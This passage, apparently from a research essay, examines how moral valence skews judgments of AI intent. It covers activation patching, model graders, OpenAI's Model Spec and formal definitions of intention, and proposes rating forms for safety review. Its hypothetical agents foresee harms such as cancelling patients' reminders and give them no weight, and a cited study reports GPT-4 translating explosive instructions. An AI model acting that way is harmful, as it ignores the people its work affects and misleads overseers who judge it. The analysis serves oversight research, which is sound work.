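1. Run the same scenario through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model.
2. Copy the pretrained version's activations at one chosen layer.
3. Put them in place of the fine-tuned version's activations at that layer.
4. Let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the calculation and produce a rating.
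5. Do this for all 80 scenarios, calculate the gap, and then repeat the procedure at every other layer.

At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral 7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B.

The patch seemed to do little harm to the models' general performance. Across four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in Llama, 0.2 in Mistral and 1.5 in Gemma. Mistral's scores on individual benchmarks changed more. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%.

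These benchmarks are a poor test of whether the patched models can still judge intention. The pretrained models averaged only 0.4 to 3.7 points below the fine-tuned ones, so a model could lose much of what fine-tuning added and still score well. On MMLU, all three patched models scored within one point of their pretrained versions. But they kept part of the improvement on TruthfulQA, so patching does not completely undo fine-tuning.

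The procedure effectively joins the pretrained model's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper layers. If the pretrained layers pass on little relevant information about the scenario, the gap might disappear because the model's answers once again don't depend on the story, not because the model has become neutral.

The patching results also complicate the claim that the bias is located in the middle and later layers. For the benchmark tests, the researchers patched Llama at layer 11 of 32, where the remaining gap was small. All the fine-tuned layers above that point were still in place, so those layers cannot produce the full gap without input from the lower fine-tuned layers.

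Raimondi and colleagues report the gap between the harm and help ratings after patching but not the mean ratings, which would be very informative. Ratings of 8 for both harm and help would mean that foresight was enough for the model to rate an effect as intentional. Ratings of 2 would suggest that the effect also had to be a goal. Ratings of 5 might have many explanations, including that the scenario had no influence on the ratings. The stories in which Bill aims at the deaths or knows nothing of the danger would again help to distinguish these possibilities.

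Another useful check would be to choose the layer using half of the scenarios and measure the gap on the other half. The researchers used the same 80 scenarios to find the best layer and to report its result, which makes a gap close to zero easier to find.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes using probes to check what information a patched model retains. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a specific piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the agent intended or foresaw the outcome. If a probe could still recover Bill's knowledge and goals after the patch, the model would at least have the information it needs to judge him. The study covers only negative outcomes, so it doesn't test the side-effect effect.

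### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can involve several kinds of training, and Raimondi and colleagues did not separate supervised fine-tuning, which uses example replies, from training on human preferences between replies. Developers who want to prevent the asymmetry could change the examples if those cause it, but if it comes from people's preferences, they would have to look at what those people reward.

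Itzhak and colleagues (2023) tested older models for other biases. One was the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose an option when its gain was certain. The score was 0.00 for a pretrained GPT-3 model, 0.24 for a version trained to follow instructions and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. In the T5 family, instruction training alone raised a bias in judging whether arguments are valid from −0.03 to 0.50. Either kind of training might therefore contribute to the side-effect effect in language models.

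A later study makes pretraining look more important. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across 32 biases, models that shared a pretrained base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. Fine-tuning lowered some bias scores in a model called OLMo, so it did not always increase bias.

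The same swap would work for the side-effect effect. Llama and Gemma could be fine-tuned on each other's data. If the gap followed the data, that would point to fine-tuning as the source, but if it stayed with the base model, that would suggest that fine-tuning brings out something already in the base model. Raimondi and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they write of "latent asymmetries" in the pretrained models.

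Models can also have biases that people don't share to the same extent. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". Raimondi and colleagues cite that study to support the view that alignment training can amplify existing asymmetries. A tendency to answer "no" could distort a yes/no test of the side-effect effect, for example by hiding a model's inclination to call harm intentional.

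### Newer models and familiar experiments

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeated Knobe's chairman and lieutenant experiments on more recent models. They scored the probability that the human and model data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists, with 1 meaning complete agreement. In a check on four models, the average score for Knobe's study was 0.968, while single models averaged 0.397 across all 12 studies in the benchmark. The side-effect effect is evidently one of the easier human patterns to reproduce.

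If the evidence for a gap was clear, the score would be close to 1 whether a model showed a gap of 60 percentage points or 100, so a high score does not mean that the effect is the same size in models as in people. Liu and colleagues tested mostly small or fast models, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Knobe's experiment is famous, so models may have been trained on descriptions of it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names in the stories with general descriptions, the score fell only to 0.916. They also asked two models to identify the study. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it every time and GPT-OSS-120B in only 5% of runs, but both scored above 0.99. A model can evidently reproduce the result without being able to identify the experiment, though it may still have learned the usual answers from similar stories.

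Naming the experiment can change a model's answers in other cases. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the same GPT-OSS-120B on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never followed them when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Bose also compared textbook tasks with versions built from invented material. A similar test would show whether the side-effect effect persists when a new story appears in an ordinary grading task, with nothing to suggest a psychology experiment.

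Even when models and people give similar answers, they may do so for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how models and people rated a physician who either reports fraudulent billing or keeps quiet. Most models ranked the physician's moral character much as people did. But people rated the physician's wish to help others about equally in both cases, while all five models rated it higher when the physician reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. If models also infer kind motives from good side effects, that might explain why most of the fine-tuned models rated help as more intentional than people did.

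### When one model grades another

Suppose a safety team asks a grader to rate, from 0 to 10, how intentionally the coding assistant broke or fixed a colleague's report. If the grader responded as Gemma 27B did to the 80 scenarios, it would give about 10 when the report broke and about 4 when it was fixed. A team that counted everything above 5 as intentional would conclude that the assistant broke the report intentionally but fixed it by accident, even though, according to its log, it had the same lack of interest in the report both times.

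Training the assistant on these ratings would discourage it from causing foreseen harm, which may well be what the team wants. But the ratings would not reliably show whether the training had changed the assistant's goals.

Adding more graders would not necessarily solve the problem. A panel of people, such as a jury, would often include someone who did not call the harm intentional, but copies of one model might all call it intentional, as GPT-3.5's unanimous blame for the chairman suggests. Averaging their ratings would make the result more consistent but no more accurate.

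People's ratings can also change with practice. In Ngo and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of harm fell and their ratings of help rose as they worked through the scenarios. When a model grades each transcript in a new conversation, the transcripts it graded earlier don't affect its ratings.

Access to better evidence may not be enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two model judges that used tools to check whether a program had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved. The judge that had first received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, still failed the program with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This bias differs from the side-effect effect, but it shows that a grader can verify the facts and still reach the wrong verdict.

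*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) proposes that language models estimate how intentional an agent is, so that a separate program can calculate how wrong the action seems. To account for the side-effect effect, the program raises the agent's intentionality when the outcome is bad. If the language model's estimate already reflects the outcome, the program will count the same harm twice.

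*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people, so that the morality of an outcome doesn't bias the models' conclusions about intentions. This is attractive if the side-effect effect is an error, but if the effect is part of what "intentionally" means, a model that didn't show it would use the word differently from the people who read its reports.

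A safety team would take a large risk by using layer patching to build such a grader before somebody shows that a patched model can still tell a goal from an accident. A grader that ignored the scenario would treat harm and help alike, but it would also fail to detect an assistant that broke the report on purpose.

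## Can a specification use the word "intended" without importing values?

Developers also use the word "intended" before a system acts, when they write down how it should behave. An assistant such as ChatGPT serves people who disagree about religion, politics and how to raise children. If its developers tell it to do what its user intends, they seem to avoid deciding who is right.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined this aim in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment".

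The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them is aligned even if the user prefers oranges. An aligned assistant can also fail to notice a bad side effect, or notice it without realising that the user would mind. Christiano treats getting a system to try to do the right thing as a separate problem from working out what the right thing is.

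Christiano also admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what counts as a machine's motive, and we can't assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its developers trained it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise it. He thought that "what H wants" was even harder to define than "trying".

Companies now publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says there is little independent guidance on how to write them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people to choose and act for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI calls the first of these,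 faithfulness, "the foundation of this approach" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It wants the model to grasp what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

### The objection

Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to cut its monthly computing bill, and the agent shuts down an old server that costs £400 a month. In one version, the server also sends patients appointment reminders, and the shutdown stops them. In the other, a newer system sends the reminders, but a fault makes the old server send everybody two more copies, and the shutdown stops only these duplicates. In both versions, the agent notes the side effect in its log before the shutdown and gives it no weight.

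If people judge the agent as they judge the chairman, they will say that it stopped the reminders intentionally but did not stop the duplicates intentionally. This suggests an objection to intent alignment:

1. A specification uses "intended" and related words in their ordinary sense.
2. In that sense, whether someone intended a foreseen result depends partly on whether the result is good or bad.
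3. The specification therefore contains moral judgments that it does not state.

These judgments would come from whoever applies the specification, not from the user whose intent it is meant to serve. Chinese students who cared a lot about the environment were much more likely than others to say that the chairman intended to harm it. Two raters could likewise read the same log and agree about everything the agent knew and wanted, but disagree about what it intended because one cares more about missed appointments.

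OpenAI's specification openly lists harm minimization as one of its values. The objection is that harm may also affect how people apply the first value, faithfulness to intent. A rater could then count the harm to patients twice, as a juror might.

### Goals and side effects

One reply is that specifications use "intent" mainly for goals, whereas the side-effect effect concerns results nobody is aiming at. If a user asks for a translation, the translation is the goal. On Pettit and Knobe's account, moral judgment hardly affects such cases.

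The reply works well for instructions about what a system should do next. Suppose the agent warns the clinic's manager about the reminders, and she says she doesn't care about them and just wants a lower bill. Most people would probably say she stopped the reminders intentionally. But an agent faithful to her intent doesn't have to make sure they stop. If a free service offered to send them, the agent would have no reason to block it. "Do what she intends" is a sensible instruction only if it refers to her goals and the means she has chosen. In such an instruction, "intends" has a narrower sense than "intentionally" has in the chairman's case, so the first premise is false.

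However, specifications also deal with side effects. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) emphasised "minimizing unintended consequences". One of the spec's examples of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The 2026 version has more guidance on side effects, according to Newsroom America.

The phrase "unintended consequences" is a problem for the reply. If a foreseen harm counts as intended and a foreseen benefit does not, an agent told to minimise unintended consequences should try to avoid ending the duplicates, which is a benefit, but need not worry about ending the reminders, which is a harm. OpenAI obviously doesn't want this. Readers understand the phrase correctly because they take it to mean *unwelcome* consequences that the user did not ask for. They supply "unwelcome" themselves, and to apply it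 they need some view of what is bad, or at least of what the user would mind. The studies of "intentionally" don't show how people use "unintended", but readers would have to add "unwelcome" either way, because nobody would ask a system to minimise unintended benefits.

Writing "side effect" instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because programmers use that term for any change a program makes outside its own calculation. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples, and either could be what the user asked for.

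The 2026 version also lets users explicitly override the guidance on side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI moved it from the root level, which no user or developer can override, to the user level. The manager could therefore tell the agent to ignore the reminders. If the agent should still refuse, the reason has to come from the value of minimising harm, so it is openly a moral reason.

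### "Intent" and "intentionally"

The second premise is weaker for some words than for others. OpenAI mostly writes "intent", and people are much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's *intention* than that he harmed it *intentionally*. A specification that consistently used the noun would probably import fewer moral judgments, but it might still import some, since more people said the harm was his intention than said the help was.

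The adverb also appears in a promise OpenAI makes about its own conduct. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that in its own products the company will never use system messages, which are instructions it can add to a conversation, "to intentionally compromise objectivity". Suppose OpenAI saved money by adding a system message that limits answers to a hundred words, knowing that answers about disputed questions would often leave out one side. OpenAI could say that it had kept its promise because it was only trying to save money. Many readers would say that it had compromised objectivity intentionally. Replacing "intentionally" with "knowingly" would make the promise clearly cover side effects that OpenAI foresaw, while "with the aim of compromising objectivity" would limit it to cases where that was the goal.

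### A causal definition

A specification could also define "intended" without referring to good or bad. The first premise would then be false, because the word would no longer have its ordinary sense. The previous Model Spec's list of definitions includes "assistant", "tool" and "token" but not "intent".

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines as well as people. Put simply, an agent intended to cause a result with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same result. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would be just as happy not to if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she intends to make them grow.

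To apply this to the clinic, suppose the agent cares only about how many pounds it saves each month. Shutting down the server scores 400, and the alternative, doing nothing, normally scores 0. The table shows what doing nothing would score if one of the results were guaranteed.

| Result guaranteed to happen anyway | Score for doing nothing | As good as shutting down the server? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
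| The bill falls by £400 | 400 | Yes | Intended |
| The server goes offline | 400 | Yes | Intended |
| The reminders stop | 0 | No | Not intended |
| The duplicates stop | 0 | No | Not intended |

The agent intends its goal (lowering the bill) and its means (taking the server offline). It does not intend either side effect, because neither gives it a reason to act.

The full definition is about policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative it could have followed. Y is a set of results that includes the one in question, and W is the set of circumstances in which those results are guaranteed. EU is expected utility, the average score the agent expects. Simplifying the notation of Ward and colleagues, the main condition is:

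EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, if Y turns out as it would under π in circumstances W)

For the lower bill, the condition is 400 ≤ 400, which is true. For the reminders, it is 400 ≤ 0, which is false.

A further condition is that no smaller Y or W also satisfies the inequality. Without it, side effects could count as intended. If the lower bill and the end of the reminders were both guaranteed, doing nothing would score 400, so the two together pass the test. But the lower bill passes by itself, so the agent does not intend to stop the reminders. The limit on W rules out lucky results. For example, a video service may gain viewing time because someone falls asleep with the app running, but it does not intend that extra time if nothing it could have done would have changed it.

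### An agent that cares a little

The verdicts in the table depend on the agent's indifference to patients. Developers usually try to train agents to be helpful and avoid harm, so a real agent might have slight preferences about both side effects. If it treated losing the reminders as a £100 loss and ending the duplicates as a £50 gain, it would still shut down the server in both versions.

In the harmful version, shutting down the server is now worth 300. If the lower bill were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth more, at 400. The lower bill is enough to explain the agent's choice, so the agent does not intend to stop the reminders.

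In the helpful version, shutting down the server is worth 450. Doing nothing would be worth 400 if only the lower bill were guaranteed, and would match 450 only if the end of the duplicates were guaranteed too. The agent therefore counts as intending to stop the duplicates, even though it would have shut down the server for the money alone.

Under this definition, the agent intends the help but not the harm, which is the opposite of what people usually say about the chairman. The definition is still neutral in an important sense, because its verdicts depend on the agent's values, not the judge's. But it may count help as intended too readily. The ferry driver who is rather pleased to wake her neighbours isn't driving down the lane in order to wake them, and the agent isn't shutting down the server in order to spare patients some extra messages.

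### Direct and indirect intent

Ward and colleagues designed their definition to capture direct intent, which requires the agent to want the result. They contrast it with indirect intent, which Hal Ashton included in his 2022 work on legal definitions of intent for algorithms. Indirect intent also covers the "almost certain side-effects of directly intended outcomes". In Ashton's version of the insurance bombing, the bomber indirectly intends to murder the people on board.

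The table compares the verdicts on the clinic's indifferent agent. It assumes that people would judge the agent as they judge the chairman, which is uncertain for software, and that the Model Penal Code's categories apply to the agent as they would to a person.

| Standard | The reminders stop | The duplicates stop |
|---|---|---|
| Five-component model | Not intentional | Not intentional |
| Ordinary use of "intentionally" | Usually intentional | Usually not intentional |
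| Model Penal Code | Knowledge, not purpose | Knowledge, not purpose |
| Causal definition | Not intended | Not intended |
| Indirect intent | Indirectly intended | Indirectly intended |

Only ordinary usage treats the two side effects differently. The other four standards show that a specification can define intent without referring to good and bad. But those four conflict, and someone who only wants a neutral definition has no reason to choose one over another.

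The choice between definitions can still have moral consequences. Under the causal definition, an agent that knowingly leaves thousands of patients without reminders "did not intend" any of the missed appointments. A company could truthfully publish that statement, but most readers would find it misleading. If the company used indirect intent, it would have to say that the agent intended every result it was nearly sure of, including trivial ones.

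### People still have to apply the definition

Defining a word doesn't guarantee that people will use it as defined. When researchers gave people legal definitions of "knowingly" and the other guilty states of mind, their answers changed little. A formal definition might work better if a computer could apply it without relying on anyone's judgment.

Ward and colleagues propose a way to test for intention by observing behaviour. Researchers guarantee a result, and if the system then changes what it does, it intended that result. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition for a system that always makes the best choice for its goals and switches to another policy only when that policy is strictly better.

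They illustrate the test with agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. The first agent shows why Christiano warned against equating a system's motives with its training objective.

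The test can also give a misleading answer. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. The researchers suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence mentioned C-4, or that the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

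The same thing could happen at the clinic. If researchers told an agent trained to avoid harm that the reminders had already stopped, it might drop the work on the bill and try to restore them. Under the test, that change in behaviour would indicate that it had intended to stop the reminders. If researchers told it instead that the duplicates had already stopped, it would probably shut down the server as before. The test would then produce the same asymmetry as ordinary usage, even though nobody had made a moral judgment.

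Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a different measure, which they developed with cases such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian in mind. They compare the probability that the agent's policy leads to a result (P) with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set would give (Pmin and Pmax):

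intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

A quotient near 1 is evidence of intentional behaviour if the difference between Pmax and Pmin is large enough. This difference is called the scope of agency because it measures how much the agent could affect the result.

This formula contains no moral term either, but it can fail to distinguish side effects from goals. Shutting down the server is certain to stop the reminders, while doing nothing leaves them running, so the quotient is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1. The end of the duplicates also scores 1. To tell the two apart, we need a scenario in which the reminders come from another server that costs nothing to run. The agent would then leave them alone, and the quotient would be 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate alternative scenarios only if the original is inconclusive, and here the original would already count as strong evidence that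 the agent acted intentionally.

People also have to choose the comparison set. In the car example, the researchers exclude cars that drive unreasonably slowly, so someone must decide what is reasonable. At the clinic, an analyst might think that any reasonable policy must save at least £400. If shutting down the server were the only way to do that, Pmin and Pmax would both be 1. The scope of agency would then be 0, leaving too little evidence to conclude anything about the agent's intentions. An analyst who thought it reasonable to keep the server for the patients' sake would reach the opposite verdict with the same formula.

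Other definitions rely more directly on human judgment. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer oversight. The method measures how much a system behaves like an intentional agent in general, not whether it intended a particular result.

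None of the five dimensions mentions good or bad, but moral judgment could still affect the foresight score. People are more willing to say that the chairman knew about a harm than that he knew about a benefit. If human scorers did the same with an AI system, they might give it 3 for foresight after a harmful side effect and 2 after a helpful one. If its scores on the other four dimensions totaled 12, its average would be 3.0 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, which would put it on different levels. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that they have not yet shown that human scoring is reliable.

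OpenAI uses both people and models to check whether its systems follow the Model Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Spec. To check the rubrics that guide the grading, people label sample responses as compliant or not, and OpenAI compares the grader's results with their labels. When the two disagree, OpenAI reviews the case to see whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This should catch many mistakes, but if people and the grader share the asymmetry, their labels will agree and nobody will review the case.

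### If the asymmetry is a mistake

The last reply to the second premise is that moral valence may distort people's judgments without being part of what "intended" means. The specification would then be neutral, and only its readers would be biased. The distinction matters philosophically, but raters would produce the same labels either way. In practice, it mainly affects how a developer could respond. Training might correct raters who are making a mistake by their own standards, but if they are using the word correctly, the developer needs a different word or an explicit definition.

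The asymmetry might also come from a sound inference, with people using norms as evidence of what someone wants. A specification needs its model to make such inferences. The clinic's manager never mentioned the reminders, but almost any manager would want patients to keep receiving them. An agent that assumes she does is making a factual guess about her wishes, which she can correct.

There is a risk that the agent might trust its guess over her answer. Mowshowitz quotes the new Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI asks the model to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked and to raise those consequences when appropriate, but not to treat its prediction as a decision they have already made.

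At the clinic, the agent should therefore tell the manager about the reminders before it shuts down the server, but it might not mention the duplicates in advance. This difference is reasonable because people usually want to hear about problems more urgently than about small benefits. The agent's sense of good and bad influences when it speaks up, but the manager still decides what happens.

### The case for keeping the moral meaning

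Some moral loading may be useful in a safety review. Saying that the agent stopped the reminders intentionally draws attention to a harm it foresaw and did nothing to avoid. "The agent did not intend to stop the reminders" may be correct under the causal definition, but it makes the incident sound like an accident. Overlooking a harm is also usually worse than examining a harmless log, so applying "intentionally" too readily to harms is the safer error.

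But a specification can address harm without using the word "intended". Newsroom America reports that, under the new Model Spec, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The clinic's agent fails that requirement whether or not it intended to stop the reminders.

Using "intentionally" for both also makes it harder to decide how to fix the agent, because the fix depends on why it stopped the reminders. If its goal was to make patients miss their appointments, its developers need to find out how it acquired that goal. If it considered only the bill, they need to make it give more weight to the people its work affects.

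## How to ask raters about intent

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 cases in which an AI agent foresaw a side effect but did not seek it. In 500 cases the side effect is harmful, and in 500 it is helpful. Raters say whether the agent caused each one intentionally. If they answer at the rates that Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found in Germany for the chairman, they will call about 452 of the harmful side effects intentional, but only about 38 of the helpful ones.

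Of these 490 "intentional" labels, 92% were given to harmful results. A person could match about 91% of all the labels without reading the logs, by marking every harmful result as intentional and every helpful one as unintentional.

A model trained to predict the labels would learn the same rule and label harm as intent. In every case the agent foresaw the result but did not seek it, so those facts don't help predict a rater's answer, while whether the result was morally good or bad does.

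Having several raters vote on each case could make this worse. If five people judged each case independently at the German rates and the developer kept the majority answer, the valence rule would match more than 99% of the labels. The vote would remove most of the dissenting answers, which are the only sign that people disagree about such cases.

A real training set would also contain goals and accidents. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 results that the agent aimed for and 1,000 that it did not foresee, with half of each group harmful. Raters call all of the first group intentional and none of the second. A rule based on valence alone now matches only 64% of the 3,000 labels, while a rule based only on the agent's aims matches 84%. A rule that uses valence for foreseen side effects and aims for everything else matches 97%. Training on these labels would teach the model something about aims,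 but it would still reward the model for calling a foreseen side effect intentional because it was harmful.

Real outcomes also vary more than in this illustration. If raters called outcomes intentional at the rates non-autistic adults did for ugly and beautiful street furniture, 66% of the "intentional" labels would be for harmful outcomes, and the valence rule would match 66% of all labels. Many results are mixed, as when an agent's change breaks one report and fixes two others.

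### Intent labels already in use

Public records of AI incidents already include labels for intent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. The AI Incident Database uses this definition, and one count on its site shows 416 intentional incidents, 560 unintentional ones and 12 others.

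The definition treats good and bad results alike, but it does not separate goals from side effects. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money expects the victim to lose it. A company that releases a chatbot may expect it to give some people bad medical advice. Both harms are intentional under the definition, although only the fraudster needs the harm to happen.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, which uses labels from a language model, reports that a growing proportion of incidents are caused intentionally. It also reports more fraud and scams, which may explain much of the increase. But the intent label alone can't show whether more people are setting out to do harm or more companies are releasing systems they expect to fail.

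Models can also extend a small set of human judgments to many more cases. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted labels for 2,285 incidents, including whether each was intentional, and experts corrected them. The experts' agreement was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model fine-tuned on these labels was right about intent in 78% of test cases, and the researchers used it to label all 54,386 incidents in their collection. Good agreement between experts doesn't rule out the side-effect effect, since they may share it. A collection of harmful incidents can't reveal the effect either, because it has no helpful cases for comparison.

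### Four questions instead of one

A better form would ask separately about the things raters may be combining when they say "intentionally". The table shows such a form, with example answers for the coding assistant that clears a folder to free up disk space, knowing how this will affect a colleague's report.

| Question | Possible answers | The report breaks | The report is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
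| What part did the result play in the agent's plan? | Goal; means to a goal; knowingly but not as a goal or means; not foreseen; can't tell | Knowingly but not as a goal or means | Knowingly but not as a goal or means |
| How likely did the agent think the result was? | 0% to 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Was the agent permitted to accept the result? | 1 (clearly not) to 7 (clearly) | 2 | 7 |
| How bad or good was the result? | −3 to +3 | −2 | +2 |

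The two cases now get different answers only on permission and outcome, where they really do differ. For the question about the plan, raters could also give their confidence from 1 to 5, so that a guess counts less than a firm answer. They should copy the line of the log that supports their answer, or choose "can't tell" if there isn't one.

*Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* gives a good reason to ask raters about aims and foresight separately. When a side effect was helpful, people thought the experimenters were asking whether helping was what the agent was intentionally doing, or why the agent had acted. When it was harmful, they thought the question was whether the agent had acted intentionally while knowing that harm would follow. With separate questions, raters have to judge both aims and foresight in every case.

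The "knowingly" option lets raters record that someone foresaw an effect without calling the effect intentional. Most people chose it for the chairman in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*. "Means to a goal" needs its own option because people in Cova's version of that test rarely chose "intentionally" even when the harm was a means. Raters will need practice with this option, because people often confuse means with side effects even after reading an explanation.

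Separate answers also let a team decide later how to combine them. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of agents that operate computers, used a language model to judge whether their behaviour was unsafe. The judge found slightly more unsafe behaviour when it considered only whether the agent was aware of a risk than when it also considered what the agent intended. In one example, the agent only opened a text file to check it, and the judge rated this step unsafe under the awareness rule but safe under the combined one. A team that stores only the final verdict has to rate everything again to apply a different rule.

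The layout of the form can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier work in which people's labels of posts for hate speech and offensive language changed when the task was split over two screens or the questions came in a different order. It adds that questions of opinion are more sensitive to these effects than questions of fact, which suggests that the answers about permission and badness will be the least stable.

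Language models have similar problems. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models rate descriptions of businesses, and many of their ratings changed depending on whether they judged the criteria one at a time or together. The order in which they read two descriptions also affected the results. A team should therefore choose one layout and keep it, randomize the order of the answer options, and report how much that order changes the results.

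### Judging before the outcome is known

Raters usually know how things turned out, which can affect what they think the agent should have expected. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants that measured this influence and tried three ways to reduce it.

In the main story, Ms Russel runs a strawberry farm and houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She spends this year's flood-protection money on new kitchens for them, believing there will be no flood. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

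Participants who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They also considered her more reckless, negligent and blameworthy, and thought she deserved more punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń's analysis suggests that the outcome increased blame mainly by making the flood seem more foreseeable.

To test whether people endorse this influence, another study showed 84 other participants both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About four in five judged a flood equally likely, or nearly so, for both farmers. Most also gave the farmers the same ratings for recklessness, negligence and blame, but only about half gave them the same punishment. People seem to think the outcome may matter to punishment but should not affect judgments of how likely the flood was or what the farmer should have known.

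The table shows how much the outcome affected blame and punishment under each procedure. The figures are Cohen's *d*, so a larger number means a larger influence. The first row has two figures because two sets of participants answered without any special procedure. The last column combines the flood story with a second one about a driver who speeds through an intersection.

| Procedure | Blame (flood) | Punishment (flood) | Judgments that the outcome influenced less, in both stories combined |
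|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70; 0.94 | 1.18; 1.22 | – |
| Judge the probability before reading the outcome, then again afterwards | 0.56 | 0.83 | Reasons for the agent's belief; punishment |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | All except recklessness |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 | All six |

The expert's estimate worked best, although more than half of the participants who read it still put the chance of a flood above 5%. An AI developer may be able to produce a similar estimate by running the agent many times from the same point and counting how often the harm occurs. Raters would then know how likely the harm was, but they would still have to judge whether the agent knew this.

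Judging the probability first helped least, but this isn't evidence against asking raters about intent before they see the outcome. The weak result concerns participants' second answers, given after they knew what had happened. The outcome couldn't have affected their first answers, because they hadn't read it yet. A rating form should therefore save the first answers and not let raters change them later.

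None of the ten experiments asked whether anyone acted intentionally, and none included a helpful outcome. They support these procedures for judgments of likelihood and negligence, so they are most relevant to the form's question about foresight. The procedures matter less if the assistant wrote in its log that the report would stop running, because raters then have a record of what it foresaw and hindsight can do little to distort their answers.

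Raters can also still tell whether the expected result was good or bad when the outcome is hidden. A rater who reads that clearing the folder "will break the report" knows that the agent expected harm, even if the log ends there. In Oda's experiment, people gave the lieutenant high ratings for intentionality even when none of his men died.

A team could go further and replace the side effect with "result X" until the rater has answered the question about the plan. The rater would see that the assistant ranked folders by size, noted that clearing the largest would cause X, and cleared it. From this, the rater could judge whether X was a goal, a means or neither. This method won't work for every log, since some plans make no sense unless the rater knows what X is. It also needs testing before anyone relies on it.

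### A check with the valence reversed

A team can measure the side-effect effect in its own raters by repeating the chairman experiment with its own material:

1. Choose 40 logs in which an agent foresaw a side effect.
2. Write a second version of each, changing only whether the side effect is good or bad.
3. Give each of 20 raters one version of every pair, chosen so that each rater sees 20 harmful and 20 helpful cases and ten raters judge each version.
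4. Mix these cases with ordinary work, in a different random order for each rater.
5. For each question on the form, subtract the average answer for the helpful versions from the average for the harmful ones.

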